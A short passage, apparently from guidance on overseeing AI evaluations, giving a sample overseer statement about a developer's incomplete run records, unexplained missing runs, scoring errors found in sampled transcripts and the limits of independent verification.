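In this example, the overseer could write: "The developer returned 4,850 of 5,000 registered runs. It documented the reasons for 130 of the 150 missing runs but could not explain the other 20. We read 200 randomly chosen transcripts and found scoring errors in six. We compared network activity with the gateway's log, but had no independent record of what the agents did inside the developer's own systems."
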